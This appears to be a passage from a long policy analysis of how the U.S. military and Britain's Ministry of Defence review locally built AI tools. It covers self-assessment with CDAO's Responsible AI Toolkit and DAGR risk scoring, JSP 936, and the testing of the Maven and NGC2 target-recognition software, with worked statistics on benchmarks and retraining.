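- **Record of models.** Read literally, the record covers models that a team uses "to generate or test software". The model that produces the ranking every morning does neither. The next sentence refers to tracing "AI-driven components", so the drafters probably meant to include it.
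- **Reporting.** Services must report "custom-developed code", which again fits the script better than the agent. If every agent counted, the Pentagon's software register could receive hundreds of thousands of entries, most of them for agents that nobody uses.

The sensible reading is that an agent counts as software for all these purposes once people other than its maker rely on its output. That would cover the repair agent and exclude most private experiments, but two commands could reasonably interpret the instruction differently.

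The rules also divide responsibility for mistakes unevenly. The instruction makes developers accountable for code they produce with AI, while the U.S. Army's 2024 guidance gives users of generative AI "sole responsibility" for accepting its output. The warrant officer is therefore accountable if the script drops a row, but if the script works and Gemini misjudges a gearbox fault, responsibility seems to pass to whichever mechanic followed the list without ever seeing the agent's instructions or test results.

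### Who checks the benchmark

The same "Component" defines the benchmark, verifies that the tool meets it and monitors the tool afterwards. In a large programme, different offices can do these jobs. In the battalion, one person could choose the measure, set the pass mark, run the test and declare that the tool passed without breaking any rule in the instruction. Nothing requires that person to show the results to anyone outside the battalion. A maintenance officer from another battalion could do a reasonable check in an afternoon by choosing 20 of the test mornings and scoring the tool's rankings.

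The U.S. Congress has ordered a more formal system, but it may not cover tools built by small units. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a provision of the annual defence law, creates a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess every "major" AI system by the start of 2028. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions. An agent that 30 mechanics use is far below that number, though it could reach 500 if a whole division adopted it.

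Two other parts of the law could help small units more. The defense secretary must name organisations to lead on AI in particular fields by 1 January 2027, chosen partly for their ability to set assessment standards. A lead for vehicle maintenance, if there is one, could write the benchmark once and collect test cases from many battalions. The new team must also develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI. If that process covered small tools, it would bring back the kind of approval the instruction tries to reduce, although it could be quick for uses that do little harm when they go wrong.

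The White House memo also ordered standard methods for testing AI, due within 120 days. That deadline passed around the start of October. The director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, must send the methods to White House officials for review before any publication. Some may be classified, which would make them of little use to a maintenance officer who works on an unclassified site.

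### When the maker leaves

Eventually the Army will post the warrant officer elsewhere. The instruction calls software "an enduring capability" and states that developers "remain" accountable for code they made with AI, but it doesn't explain how a developer can stay accountable after moving away and losing access to the files. It doesn't require a named successor or a shutdown date for a tool left without an owner.

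The instruction is stricter about software from outside the team. Before a team adopts an outside component, it has to consider how stable the component is and whether anyone supports it. The same questions would be useful if a second battalion borrowed the repair agent, because the only person who understood it would often have left.

The Army's low-code guidance provides for an application owner who handles maintenance, but a new owner won't automatically know what the previous one knew. The new owner would need the dated instructions, the 60 test mornings, the mechanics' rankings and a note of known failures, and could then rerun the test on the first day. If these are missing, the safest course is to switch the agent off and go back to the spreadsheet formula, especially if the model has changed since the last test.

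The instruction's record-keeping rules would preserve some of this material, and its code-sharing rule could put the script in a repository where other units can find it. The warrant officer's reasons for ranking a recovery vehicle above three cargo trucks are the part most likely to be lost, because no rule requires her to write them down.

### Guidance since September

By early December 2026 the Pentagon appeared to have published no list of exceptions and no guidance on how units should apply the instruction to their agents. A service can request an exception through an online portal, but the instruction includes no criteria or time limit for deciding requests. Much of the detail on evidence formats is left to a Pentagon cybersecurity website, so it could change without a public announcement.

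Public criticism also seems to have been scarce. Early coverage concentrated on the rules. For example, *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* (Vance, 2026) described the instruction's seven general principles and its requirements for component lists. In October, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on later Pentagon guidance to acquisition leaders about buying AI under President Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives.

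In January, the Department of War's strategy memo assigned a project called Enterprise Agents to write a playbook for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely. The playbook is the obvious place for practical advice, and the AI office's website says the department is still "building the playbook". A page in it with a worked benchmark for a common staff task would probably help the warrant officer more than another policy document.

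She also needs somewhere to report failures. The instruction requires developers and vendors to report serious security vulnerabilities but sets up no equivalent channel for wrong answers. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft of the next defence bill proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the programme accepted ordinary errors as well as cyberattacks, a battalion that found its most urgent vehicle at the bottom of the list could warn others whose agents run on the same model.

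## Responsible-AI review by the builders themselves: the Pentagon's toolkit and Britain's JSP 936

A unit that has to set its own benchmark can get help from the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online questionnaire from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. The questions cover a tool's accuracy, its purpose, the people it could harm and who is accountable for it. The unit answers them about its own work, and usually nobody else has to read the answers. Britain's Ministry of Defence also relies on project teams to assess their own AI, but each organisation has a named officer, and riskier projects go to more senior people for approval.

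### From five principles to a questionnaire

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, covering both office work and combat. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* explains that people must use proper judgment and remain responsible for the AI they build and use. They must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, and the relevant staff must understand the technology and be able to audit its data and methods. Every system must have defined uses and be tested within them. People must also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

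A captain can't test whether her app meets the principle of being "equitable" until she has decided what to measure. In 2022 the deputy secretary of defense issued an implementation pathway that divided the work of making the principles usable into 64 "lines of effort". The toolkit was one of the main results, and CDAO released it on 14 November 2023 (CDAO, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023). CDAO says it later added a version for generative AI, with 33 more tools and a screening guide that helps users decide whether generative AI suits the job.

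The original toolkit also included a list of more than 70 software tools for reducing risks, most of them open source. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* warns that listing a tool does not endorse it and that personnel still need the normal approvals before using it. A soldier who builds on an approved platform to avoid a long security review could therefore still need a security review before installing software to check her tool for bias.

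### An evaluation-drafting agent goes through the toolkit

CDAO designed the toolkit for formal programmes, where separate people set requirements, manage the purchase and build the model, but the toolkit also invites "teams of one" to use it. It advises even small teams to work through every step and role. Each item has a chart of who is responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed. A captain who builds an agent on GenAI.mil to turn a supervisor's notes into a draft performance evaluation would fill most of those roles herself.

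The assessment is called SHIELD, an acronym for six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate, log for traceability, and detect problems through continuous monitoring. CDAO spreads them over seven stages in a tool's life, from intake to use.

At intake, the captain looks for lessons from similar projects and for the laws and policies that apply. She describes the problem, sets limits on the agent's use and identifies everyone with a stake in it, according to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. Identifying stakeholders is useful because the soldiers being evaluated have the most to lose but are less obvious than the supervisors who want to save time. She also has to name a senior person who is accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks, and confirm that she has approval to proceed.

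Builders who search for earlier lessons may find few. In a review of how agencies buy AI, GAO found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons learned. If one captain built an evaluation agent and discovered that it invented awards, the next builder may find no record of the problem.

In the ideation stage, she turns the need into requirements and writes "statements of concern", each a sentence or two about something to monitor throughout the tool's life. One might be that the draft may include an achievement the notes don't support, and a busy supervisor may sign it. Another might be that soldiers whose supervisors write short notes will get weaker evaluations. For each concern, she estimates the likelihood and impact, proposes a remedy and decides how to tell whether it works. For invented achievements, she could make the agent cite the line of the notes that supports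 each sentence, then count the sentences without a valid citation.

CDAO has published two sets of questions for this stage. One refers users to CDAO's own risk guide and asks them to consider effects on society and the environment. The interactive version, the *RAI Toolkit*, refers them to a Joint Staff risk manual and has more on data privacy. It also says users need an authority to operate. A captain who builds on a platform with inherited approval may not need a separate one, but one who takes the requirement literally could easily stop there.

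The assessment stage is the most demanding. The captain has to set measures of success, decide which kinds of error matter most, examine her data for bias and plan how to switch the agent off. She also has to consider whether a tool without AI, such as a good template, would do the job. To test for bias, she could give the agent 40 sets of notes twice, changing only the soldier's job from infantryman to cook, and have a colleague who can't see the job titles pick the stronger draft in each pair. If the job made no difference, the infantry version would win 28 or more pairs only about 1 per cent of the time.

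The last four stages cover development, testing, deployment and use. By the end, the captain should have tested the agent with real users, trained them, planned how to respond to incidents and started monitoring the agent continuously. CDAO also includes a step for planning the tool's retirement, which the 2026 software instruction lacks. If she did all of this, she would have most of the evidence on accuracy, bias and monitoring that the instruction requires.

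### Scoring the risks with DAGR

The captain can score her concerns with CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*. She sorts risks into six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. For each risk she picks one of four levels of probability and one of four levels of consequence, from minor to extreme, and reads the score from a grid. In CDAO's worked example, a risk that is "likely" and "extreme" scores 12, and the score falls to 4 when a remedy makes the risk "very unlikely". Both scores are consistent with numbering each set of levels from 1 to 4 and multiplying the two numbers.

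She scores each risk again after choosing remedies, adds up the new scores in each category and compares them with limits the decision maker has set. CDAO suggests one possible set of limits: every risk below 6, no risk of harm to people or the environment, and a total below 30 in each category. A tool that exceeds the limits "should be escalated appropriately", but the guide does not specify to whom.

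The scores depend heavily on choices that look like details. Suppose the agent invents an achievement in 2 per cent of drafts, and the captain rates the consequence as major, or 3. The chance of an invention in any one draft is 2 per cent, which is "very unlikely", so the risk scores 3 and passes. But the chance of at least one in a year's 200 drafts is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%,

which is "very likely", so the same risk scores 12 and fails. Both calculations are correct. The yearly figure is more relevant to whether the battalion should use the agent, but the guide doesn't tell her which to use.

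Her remedy is also hard to test. If the citations cut inventions to one draft in 1,000, the yearly chance of at least one is about 18 per cent, just inside the lowest band, and the score falls from 12 to 3. But to be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, she would need about 3,000 drafts without an invention, or 15 years of her battalion's evaluations. She could generate 3,000 drafts from made-up notes overnight, but reading them at five minutes each would take 250 hours. In practice she will probably guess the rate, and her guess will count as much as a measurement in the final table.

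The bands are also wide. The lowest runs from zero to 20 per cent, so a one-in-five chance of an extreme outcome scores 4, the same as a one-in-a-million chance. In CDAO's example, the separate rule against harm to people would stop a tool that might injure someone, but it would stop one that might wrongly end a career only if the captain counted that as harm.

Adding the scores can penalise careful work. A captain who identifies eight operational risks that score 4 each has a total of 32 and exceeds the suggested limit, while a less thoughtful colleague who lists only two of them for the same agent has a total of 8. The guide is useful as a prompt for discussion, which is how CDAO describes it. The captain may learn something by arguing with a supervisor about whether a false achievement is "major" or "modest". The totals are much less useful for comparing one unit's tool with another's.

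### Who reads the answers

When the captain finishes, she can export her answers as a document or a machine-readable file. She should also have a list of concerns, a description of her data and an account of who is responsible for what. CDAO expects this material to help in legal and cybersecurity reviews. An agent on GenAI.mil may not get its own review of either kind, so the most likely reader is the captain or the officer who takes over the agent.

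CDAO labels some questions as gates, which teams should deal with before moving to the next stage. A shorter "LITE" version consists almost entirely of these gates and would probably suit a team of one better. But teams set the pass marks for their own gates, and a team that ignores them can still proceed. CDAO describes the toolkit as voluntary, with no legal or policy authority of its own. DAGR's questions are likewise not "go/no-go criteria".

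Autonomous weapons are a partial exception. Directive 3000.09 requires projects to show that they have plans to follow the ethical principles and the 2022 pathway, and they can use the toolkit to do so. An agent that drafts evaluations does not go through such a review. In June 2026, however, the White House ordered an update of the directive.

### Responsible AI after the January 2026 memo

Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 covers responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and models whose vendors restrict lawful military uses. He gives CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts. He also directs CDAO to bring Department of War policy guidance on AI into line with the memo.

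These orders concern what the Pentagon buys from AI companies. They would not help the captain check whether her agent invents achievements, since a benchmark for political slant measures the vendor's model, not how it behaves under her instructions. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that Hegseth wants to eliminate. The memo's list of blockers doesn't name responsible AI, but it includes "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any review.

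Hegseth neither repealed the ethical principles nor mentioned the toolkit. In February 2026, CDAO was still offering it as a "self-evaluation resource", with the principles renamed to match the Department of War. The toolkit therefore remains available and recommended, but not required. The memo also says that diversity, equity and inclusion "have no place" in the department. However, the software instruction that the Pentagon issued seven months after the memo requires a check for unintended bias, so a cautious builder would be wrong to take that line as a reason to skip the comparison between cooks and infantrymen.

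CDAO, the office behind the toolkit, has less capacity than it did. It reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when it began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The same under secretary runs the board that waives requirements in order to speed up AI. MeriTalk reported a wave of departures among CDAO's senior leaders and technical staff. Most posts in its Responsible AI Division, which was authorised to employ an AI ethicist, were already vacant, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them during the reorganisation.

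A working council meant to help the services solve responsible-AI problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on the generative AI toolkit. Staff from four organisations said the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. The council is meeting again but has no charter. As of April 2026, 29 of the pathway's 64 lines of effort were incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing problem.

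CDAO still has people working on policy. GAO describes one branch that tests AI uses against existing rules to find gaps, and another that plans to collect lessons from responsible-AI tools across the department. If the second branch succeeds, the captain searching for earlier evaluation agents might find some.

### Britain's named officers

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication sets rules for the whole ministry and the armed forces, so British teams must follow it, whereas the American toolkit is voluntary. JSP 936 implements five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Most have a close American equivalent, but human-centricity, which means considering a system's good and bad effects on people throughout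 its life, goes somewhat further.

Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it applies the rules. Teams grade their projects by ethical risk. The organisation can approve lower-risk projects itself, but the most serious risks need approval at the top of the ministry. A British captain with an evaluation agent would therefore have someone to send her assessment to other than the commander who wants the evaluations done quickly.

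The Pentagon's services and agencies also appointed responsible-AI leads early in the work on the 2022 pathway, according to GAO. But their job is to help carry out the pathway, and a captain who uses the voluntary toolkit has no duty to send them anything. The important difference is that JSP 936 links a grade to an approval.

That link gives teams a reason to choose a low grade. The American captain could honestly score the same risk as 3 or 12, and a British captain with similar freedom would know that the lower score might save her months. The senior officer could discourage this by regrading a random sample of low-graded projects. If one in ten deserved a higher grade, a check of 30 would find at least one of them 96 per cent of the time. Regrading works only for projects that teams have reported, and an agent that a corporal made at lunchtime and shared with the office may never be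 graded.

### Whether checklists change what builders do

GAO's survey is the most direct evidence on the Pentagon. Between June and August 2025, its auditors questioned ten services, commands and agencies about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four of the ten said that none of the requirements for their chosen system matched the department's responsible-AI tenets. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

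The organisations did better at putting oversight structures on paper. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. This gap is not surprising, because writing a committee into a policy is easier than finding out what might go wrong with a particular system. The systems included weapons projects for target recognition and for countering camouflage, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

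GAO cautioned that ten cases are too few to represent the department. The survey also can't show whether the toolkit helps, because it did not compare teams that used it with teams that didn't. The organisations were reporting on themselves, so their admissions of problems are more credible than their favourable answers. A headquarters also knew about these systems and chose to discuss them. Tools that soldiers build alone have probably had less attention.

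Some respondents had practical reasons for falling short. The Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force complained that companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms in their models. The captain would have the same trouble answering the toolkit's questions about training data. She can describe the notes she uploads, but not the data Google used to train Gemini.

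Research on civilian developers gives reason to doubt that principles alone change decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical dilemmas. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the main American computing society, but those participants' decisions did not differ measurably from the control group's. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and a code is vaguer than a questionnaire, so the result is stronger evidence against the five principles than against the toolkit.

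Madaio and colleagues (2020) studied checklists more directly by designing one on AI fairness with 48 practitioners. They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised checks into a regular process and support an employee who wants to raise a problem, but that much would depend on the organisation's culture. They did not measure whether the resulting AI systems were fairer. An official question that the commander has to answer could help a sergeant who has doubts about a popular app, though the commander could more easily dismiss a voluntary one.

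### What self-review is good for

Speed is the best argument for leaving the review to builders. The Responsible AI Division is far too small to review every agent, but a builder could spend an hour reviewing her own. The builder also knows things that a reviewer in Washington can't. The captain may know that her supervisors write most evaluations in the last two days before the deadline, when they are most likely to sign a draft without reading it.

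But she also wants the agent to succeed, and the toolkit lets her define the harm, score it, choose the limit and declare that the agent has passed. This can go wrong even if she is honest. If she believes supervisors will check every draft, she won't think to test whether they do. VECTOR, the suspended promotion app, is a warning because the message advertising it promised safeguards without any test results to support them.

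Builders' skill also varies widely. One question in the assessment stage is whether "the system's ontology" is "appropriate for the use case", meaning roughly whether its categories make sense. A data scientist can answer that usefully, while a supply sergeant may just write "yes". Both will complete the document, so a commander who checks only for blank spaces won't notice the difference.

This would be easier to spot if the questions required the builder to attach evidence. Instead of asking the captain how she will detect errors, the review could require her to attach 20 drafts with every unsupported sentence marked in red. Another officer with no knowledge of AI could check them against the notes in about an hour and a half. Better still, the captain could ask some of the soldiers to read their own drafts, since they know what they did last year and have a strong interest in getting it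 right. They will be quicker to report a missing achievement than an invented one, so the other officer should concentrate on finding invented ones.

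## Target-finding software tuned in the field: the 18th Airborne Corps and the 4th Infantry Division

The 18th Airborne Corps and the 4th Infantry Division have helped to tune software that finds targets. A wrong label on a drone image can send artillery shells at the wrong vehicle. Companies wrote most of the software, so it is not locally built in the way that an app written by a sergeant is, but soldiers decided what it should do and tried it in exercises. In the 4th Infantry Division, they also helped to train the models.

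### How Scarlet Dragon shaped Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to combat units. Its best-known product is Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that the 319th Battalion's maintenance officer later used to build his readiness dashboards. Maven runs image-recognition models on satellite and drone pictures, marks possible targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command.

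The 18th Airborne Corps, which sends troops to crises at short notice, developed its use of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first was a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters in 2020, according to CDAO. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that soldiers began the series themselves to improve how they worked, and that by early 2023 the corps was running an exercise every 90 to 120 days.

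In an early round, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open on a satellite image, and a Marine missile system hit it, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 trial, possibly a separate event, in which the target was a decommissioned tank. The inflatable tank was a reasonable first target for testing the data links but a strange one for testing recognition, because armies use inflatable tanks as decoys and striking one in a war would be a mistake.

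*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method, based on interviews and a visit to one of the exercises. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the corps, set goals for each 90-day cycle instead of fixed requirements. Companies then changed the software, and sometimes several worked on the same task so the corps could compare their approaches. Soldiers rehearsed with simulations before firing live rounds at practice targets. Engineers sat beside them, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them, and those notes informed the next cycle.

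Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers on a version that coped better with different conditions. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on somebody noticing the drop. Operators will see when the software wrongly marks a haystack, but they may never learn about a launcher it failed to mark.

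General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently his troops handled targets, not by whether the platform met development milestones. The project also hired a contractor, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously. Probasco left out technical details because Maven is in operational use, so the account includes no accuracy scores from that testing.

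### Speed, staffing and accuracy

Passing the first target to the missile system in 2020 took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. By August 2024 the corps could do it in under a minute, its deputy commander told Army Times. Most of that gain probably came from connecting computers that had not been connected before, rather than from more accurate target recognition, since a model takes about as long to mark the wrong vehicle as the right one.

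In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000, Probasco found. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it does not include an error rate for either cell. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed.

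Accuracy figures are scarcer and less favourable. In tests that became public in early 2024, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, while human analysts working with the corps identified 84 per cent. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the system found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022, but that count does not show how many were real.

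*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war in 2026. It estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The CSIS paper also says that performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no new accuracy score. The public figures therefore show that the system has become much faster, but not whether it now matches human analysts' 84 per cent accuracy.

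In March 2026, nearly six years after the first exercise, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. That status should make it easier to apply the normal test rules.

### One tank at Fort Carson

The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado has been testing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype that puts the Army's maps, messages, sensor data and fire missions on one network. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, leads the companies supplying the division. The division held its first NGC2 exercise, Ivy Sting 1, in September 2025. AI target recognition was introduced at Ivy Sting 2 that November.

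Soldiers and company staff spent a week training models to recognise old vehicles on the division's firing range, according to Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025). They used Chariot, a Striveworks platform. An Anduril news release, ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), describes how the models were then used. A Ghost-X drone streamed video of the range, and the models picked out what the release calls enemy T-72 tanks. A second Striveworks program, Sky Saber, designated a tank as hostile and sent its details across the network. Soldiers reviewed the details and decided to fire. Afterwards, the same models compared images from before and after the strike to check that the shells had hit the target.

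The division commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, acknowledged that this showed little. The software worked against one target, and "we kind of know where that target is," he said in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a call with reporters. He said the software had made the division faster, but he had no measurement of how much.

The range also made it trivial to tell enemy tanks from allied ones, which is one of the hardest decisions in a war. Every tank there was a target, so a program that labelled all tanks hostile would have had a perfect score. Using the same models to judge whether a strike succeeded is risky too. If a model mistakes a burnt-out truck for a tank, it may well report a destroyed tank after the strike, and the error will be recorded as a success.

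The designers want soldiers to be able to "fine-tune models at the edge", as the Army official Joseph Welch put it (Heininger 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). This means training an existing model a little further on new examples while in the field. Welch did not expect soldiers to do much manual training. He told reporters that soldiers' responses to the software's suggestions would serve as training data, and that industry would quickly fill any larger gaps the Army identified.

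Learning from soldiers' responses is convenient, but a click records only a soldier's judgment, which may be wrong. When a tired soldier accepts a false target, the model learns to treat it as real. The model gets no click for a tank it never marked, so this method cannot teach it to find the tanks it misses. Someone still has to go through complete images and label what is there.

### Security faults and continuous scanning

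Two months before the tank test, the Army's chief technology officer had called the prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo dated 5 September 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) describes the memo's finding that any authorised user could open every application and all data, regardless of clearance. The system kept no log of what users did and hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 severe code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

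The memo blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks.

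The missing log was a testing problem as well as a security problem. If soldiers' responses train the models, an investigator must be able to find out who accepted a false target and which version of the model suggested it.

Welch said that by November 2025 the Army could approve a new tool for the network in days, down from nearly a year. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before approval, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had taken it over. This is good evidence that the monitoring works, but passing these scans, like passing those in a software factory's pipeline, does not show that a retrained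 model can still recognise a tank.

### What retraining can break

Training a neural network on new images changes the same numbers that store what it learned earlier, and ordinary training does nothing to preserve that earlier learning. A model retrained on this week's images of snow can therefore get better at finding targets in snow but worse at finding them in last month's dry grass. To catch this, a regression test needs images of both kinds of terrain that nobody used for training.

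Suppose a battalion retrains its model after the first snowfall. It has 50 held-out images of vehicles taken in autumn and 50 taken in snow, each showing a different vehicle. The table gives how many vehicles each version of the model identifies correctly.

| Test images | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn (50) | 45 | 42 |
| Snow (50) | 33 | 46 |
| Total (100) | 78 | 88 |

The total has risen by ten, and the gain in snow is unlikely to be due to chance. On autumn images the score has dropped from 90 to 84 per cent, but with only 50 of those images the battalion can't tell whether the drop is real. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97 per cent for the old model and from about 71 to 93 per cent for the new one. The retrained model could be much worse in autumn terrain or slightly better.

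Comparing the two models image by image is more sensitive. Say the new model corrects two of the old one's mistakes and makes five new ones. If the models were equally good, each of these seven disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the chance of five or more going against the new model would be

(21 + 7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 29/128 ≈ 23%.

That is far too likely for the battalion to conclude that retraining did harm. If the true drop were six percentage points and the models disagreed at this rate, the battalion would need about 300 autumn images to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

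Real images would probably be worse than these invented ones. A firing range may have only a handful of wrecks, and a drone films each of them many times. Fifty frames that show five wrecks ten times each are not 50 independent trials. If the results for frames of the same wreck have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as

50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 9

independent images. If the wrecks also appeared in the training images, even those nine are too easy.

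A unit in the field will often have no held-out set. A battalion with only 300 labelled pictures of snow will want to train on all of them. It probably didn't keep last month's images either, since storage and computing power are short at the front.

Striveworks claims that its platform can detect when a model's performance drifts and retrain it "in minutes rather than months" (Striveworks (2026)). The press release mentions no regression test. If nine battalions each retrained their models once a week, a division would have about 36 new versions to test every month.

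A central organisation could build a library of held-out images from many places and seasons. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced image-recognition models for Maven, would be an obvious candidate. Each command post could carry a sealed copy that soldiers can use to test a model but not to train one, so the test would still work when jamming cut the network. Testing on a few thousand images would take minutes, and the battalion would only have to collect its own images of the new terrain. The library would need fresh images from time to time.

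The battalion should also keep the old model. Maven already lets users choose which algorithm to run, so a unit can use one model for snow and another for dry ground instead of accepting worse performance on either.

### Exercises as tests

Exercises are a good way to find faults that laboratory testers would not think of. Axios reported that an early version of the NGC2 tablet made soldiers type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in a moving vehicle. The vendors changed the login after commanders complained. In July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers took the system into the Mojave Desert for the prototype's final trial (DefenseScoop, 2026). Some temporarily lost access to parts of it, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use the tablets.

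But an exercise gives few trials of any one function. At Ivy Sting 1, howitzer crews fired 26 live missions with the new fire-control software. Even if all 26 went perfectly, the true failure rate could be nearly 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Unlike most exercises, this one included a comparison, because crews with the old equipment worked alongside those with the new software. Anduril wrote that the crews with the old equipment struggled with delays while the others fired in seconds. The company was describing its own product, but the design of the comparison was sound.

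In both programmes, people other than the software's builders did some of the scoring. MORSE tested Maven for the corps. The Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote detailed reports after several NGC2 events, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). The command's report on an exercise in early 2026 noted progress in AI applications and found the communications links resilient, though the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity. Later tests were to examine how the system copes when an enemy disrupts the network. GAO's summary includes no figure for how often the target-recognition models were right, which a commander would most need to know.

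There is also no fixed baseline, because the corps changed the software, the data feeds, the procedures and some of the people between one Scarlet Dragon and the next. If the targeting cell was faster in June than in March, any of these changes could be the reason. Changing them together was sensible because the corps wanted a better way of fighting, but it makes the scores hard to interpret.

The corps could repeat one small test at every exercise so that it can compare the results. *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026) describes how the corps evaluated drone-detection sensors in August 2026 by flying small aircraft over a test range. Testers who choose what flies know what the sensors should detect. For a similar test on the ground, the corps could park 40 vehicles, including decoys, ambulances and its own tanks, in places known only to an outside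 evaluator. The evaluator would count missed targets and false alarms, then repeat the test at the next exercise with the vehicles in new positions. Three exercises in a year would provide 120 trials.

At the end of July 2026, without waiting for figures of that kind, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to other formations, starting with the headquarters of I Corps. Ellis described the system as "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Officials told DefenseScoop that some parts of it might not move forward.

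### When a human makes the decision

In both programmes a person decides whether to fire, so the software generally doesn't need the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons. Human approval is a real protection, and Probasco's account of operators switching off bad algorithms shows that soldiers don't accept everything on the screen. People also get tired and miss things, as Ellis pointed out, so a fair comparison is between the software and a human analyst who also makes mistakes.

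Still, the software determines what that person looks at. Welch said one advantage of target recognition was that soldiers are "not searching everywhere". Suppose the 2024 figures are the chances of finding a particular tank, 60 per cent for the software and 84 per cent for an analyst. If the analyst searches the whole image as well, and the two miss tanks independently, together they will find

1 − 0.40 × 0.16 ≈ 94%

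of them. If the analyst looks only where the software has drawn a box, they will find at most 60 per cent, which is worse than the analyst working alone. The same model can therefore improve the result or damage it, depending on how busy the analyst is.

The Army's plans would leave analysts little time for each decision. If 20 people make 1,000 decisions an hour, each person has at most 72 seconds per decision. If 50 of those decisions involve false targets and the soldiers catch nine in ten, five false targets an hour will get through. Manson argues that the military's ability to cross-check targets is eroding as the process speeds up, according to GZERO Media. Targeting errors are also harder to correct than a wrong answer from a supply agent, which a clerk can usually fix the next day.

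The corps could measure how well soldiers check suggested targets at high speed. An evaluator would give each of 20 soldiers 100 suggested targets, 20 of them false, at a rate of 25 an hour, then a fresh set at 50 an hour. At each speed, the soldiers would have 400 chances in total to catch a false target, enough to reveal a substantial drop in the share they catch. The commander would then know roughly how many more false targets to expect soldiers to approve if the pace doubled.

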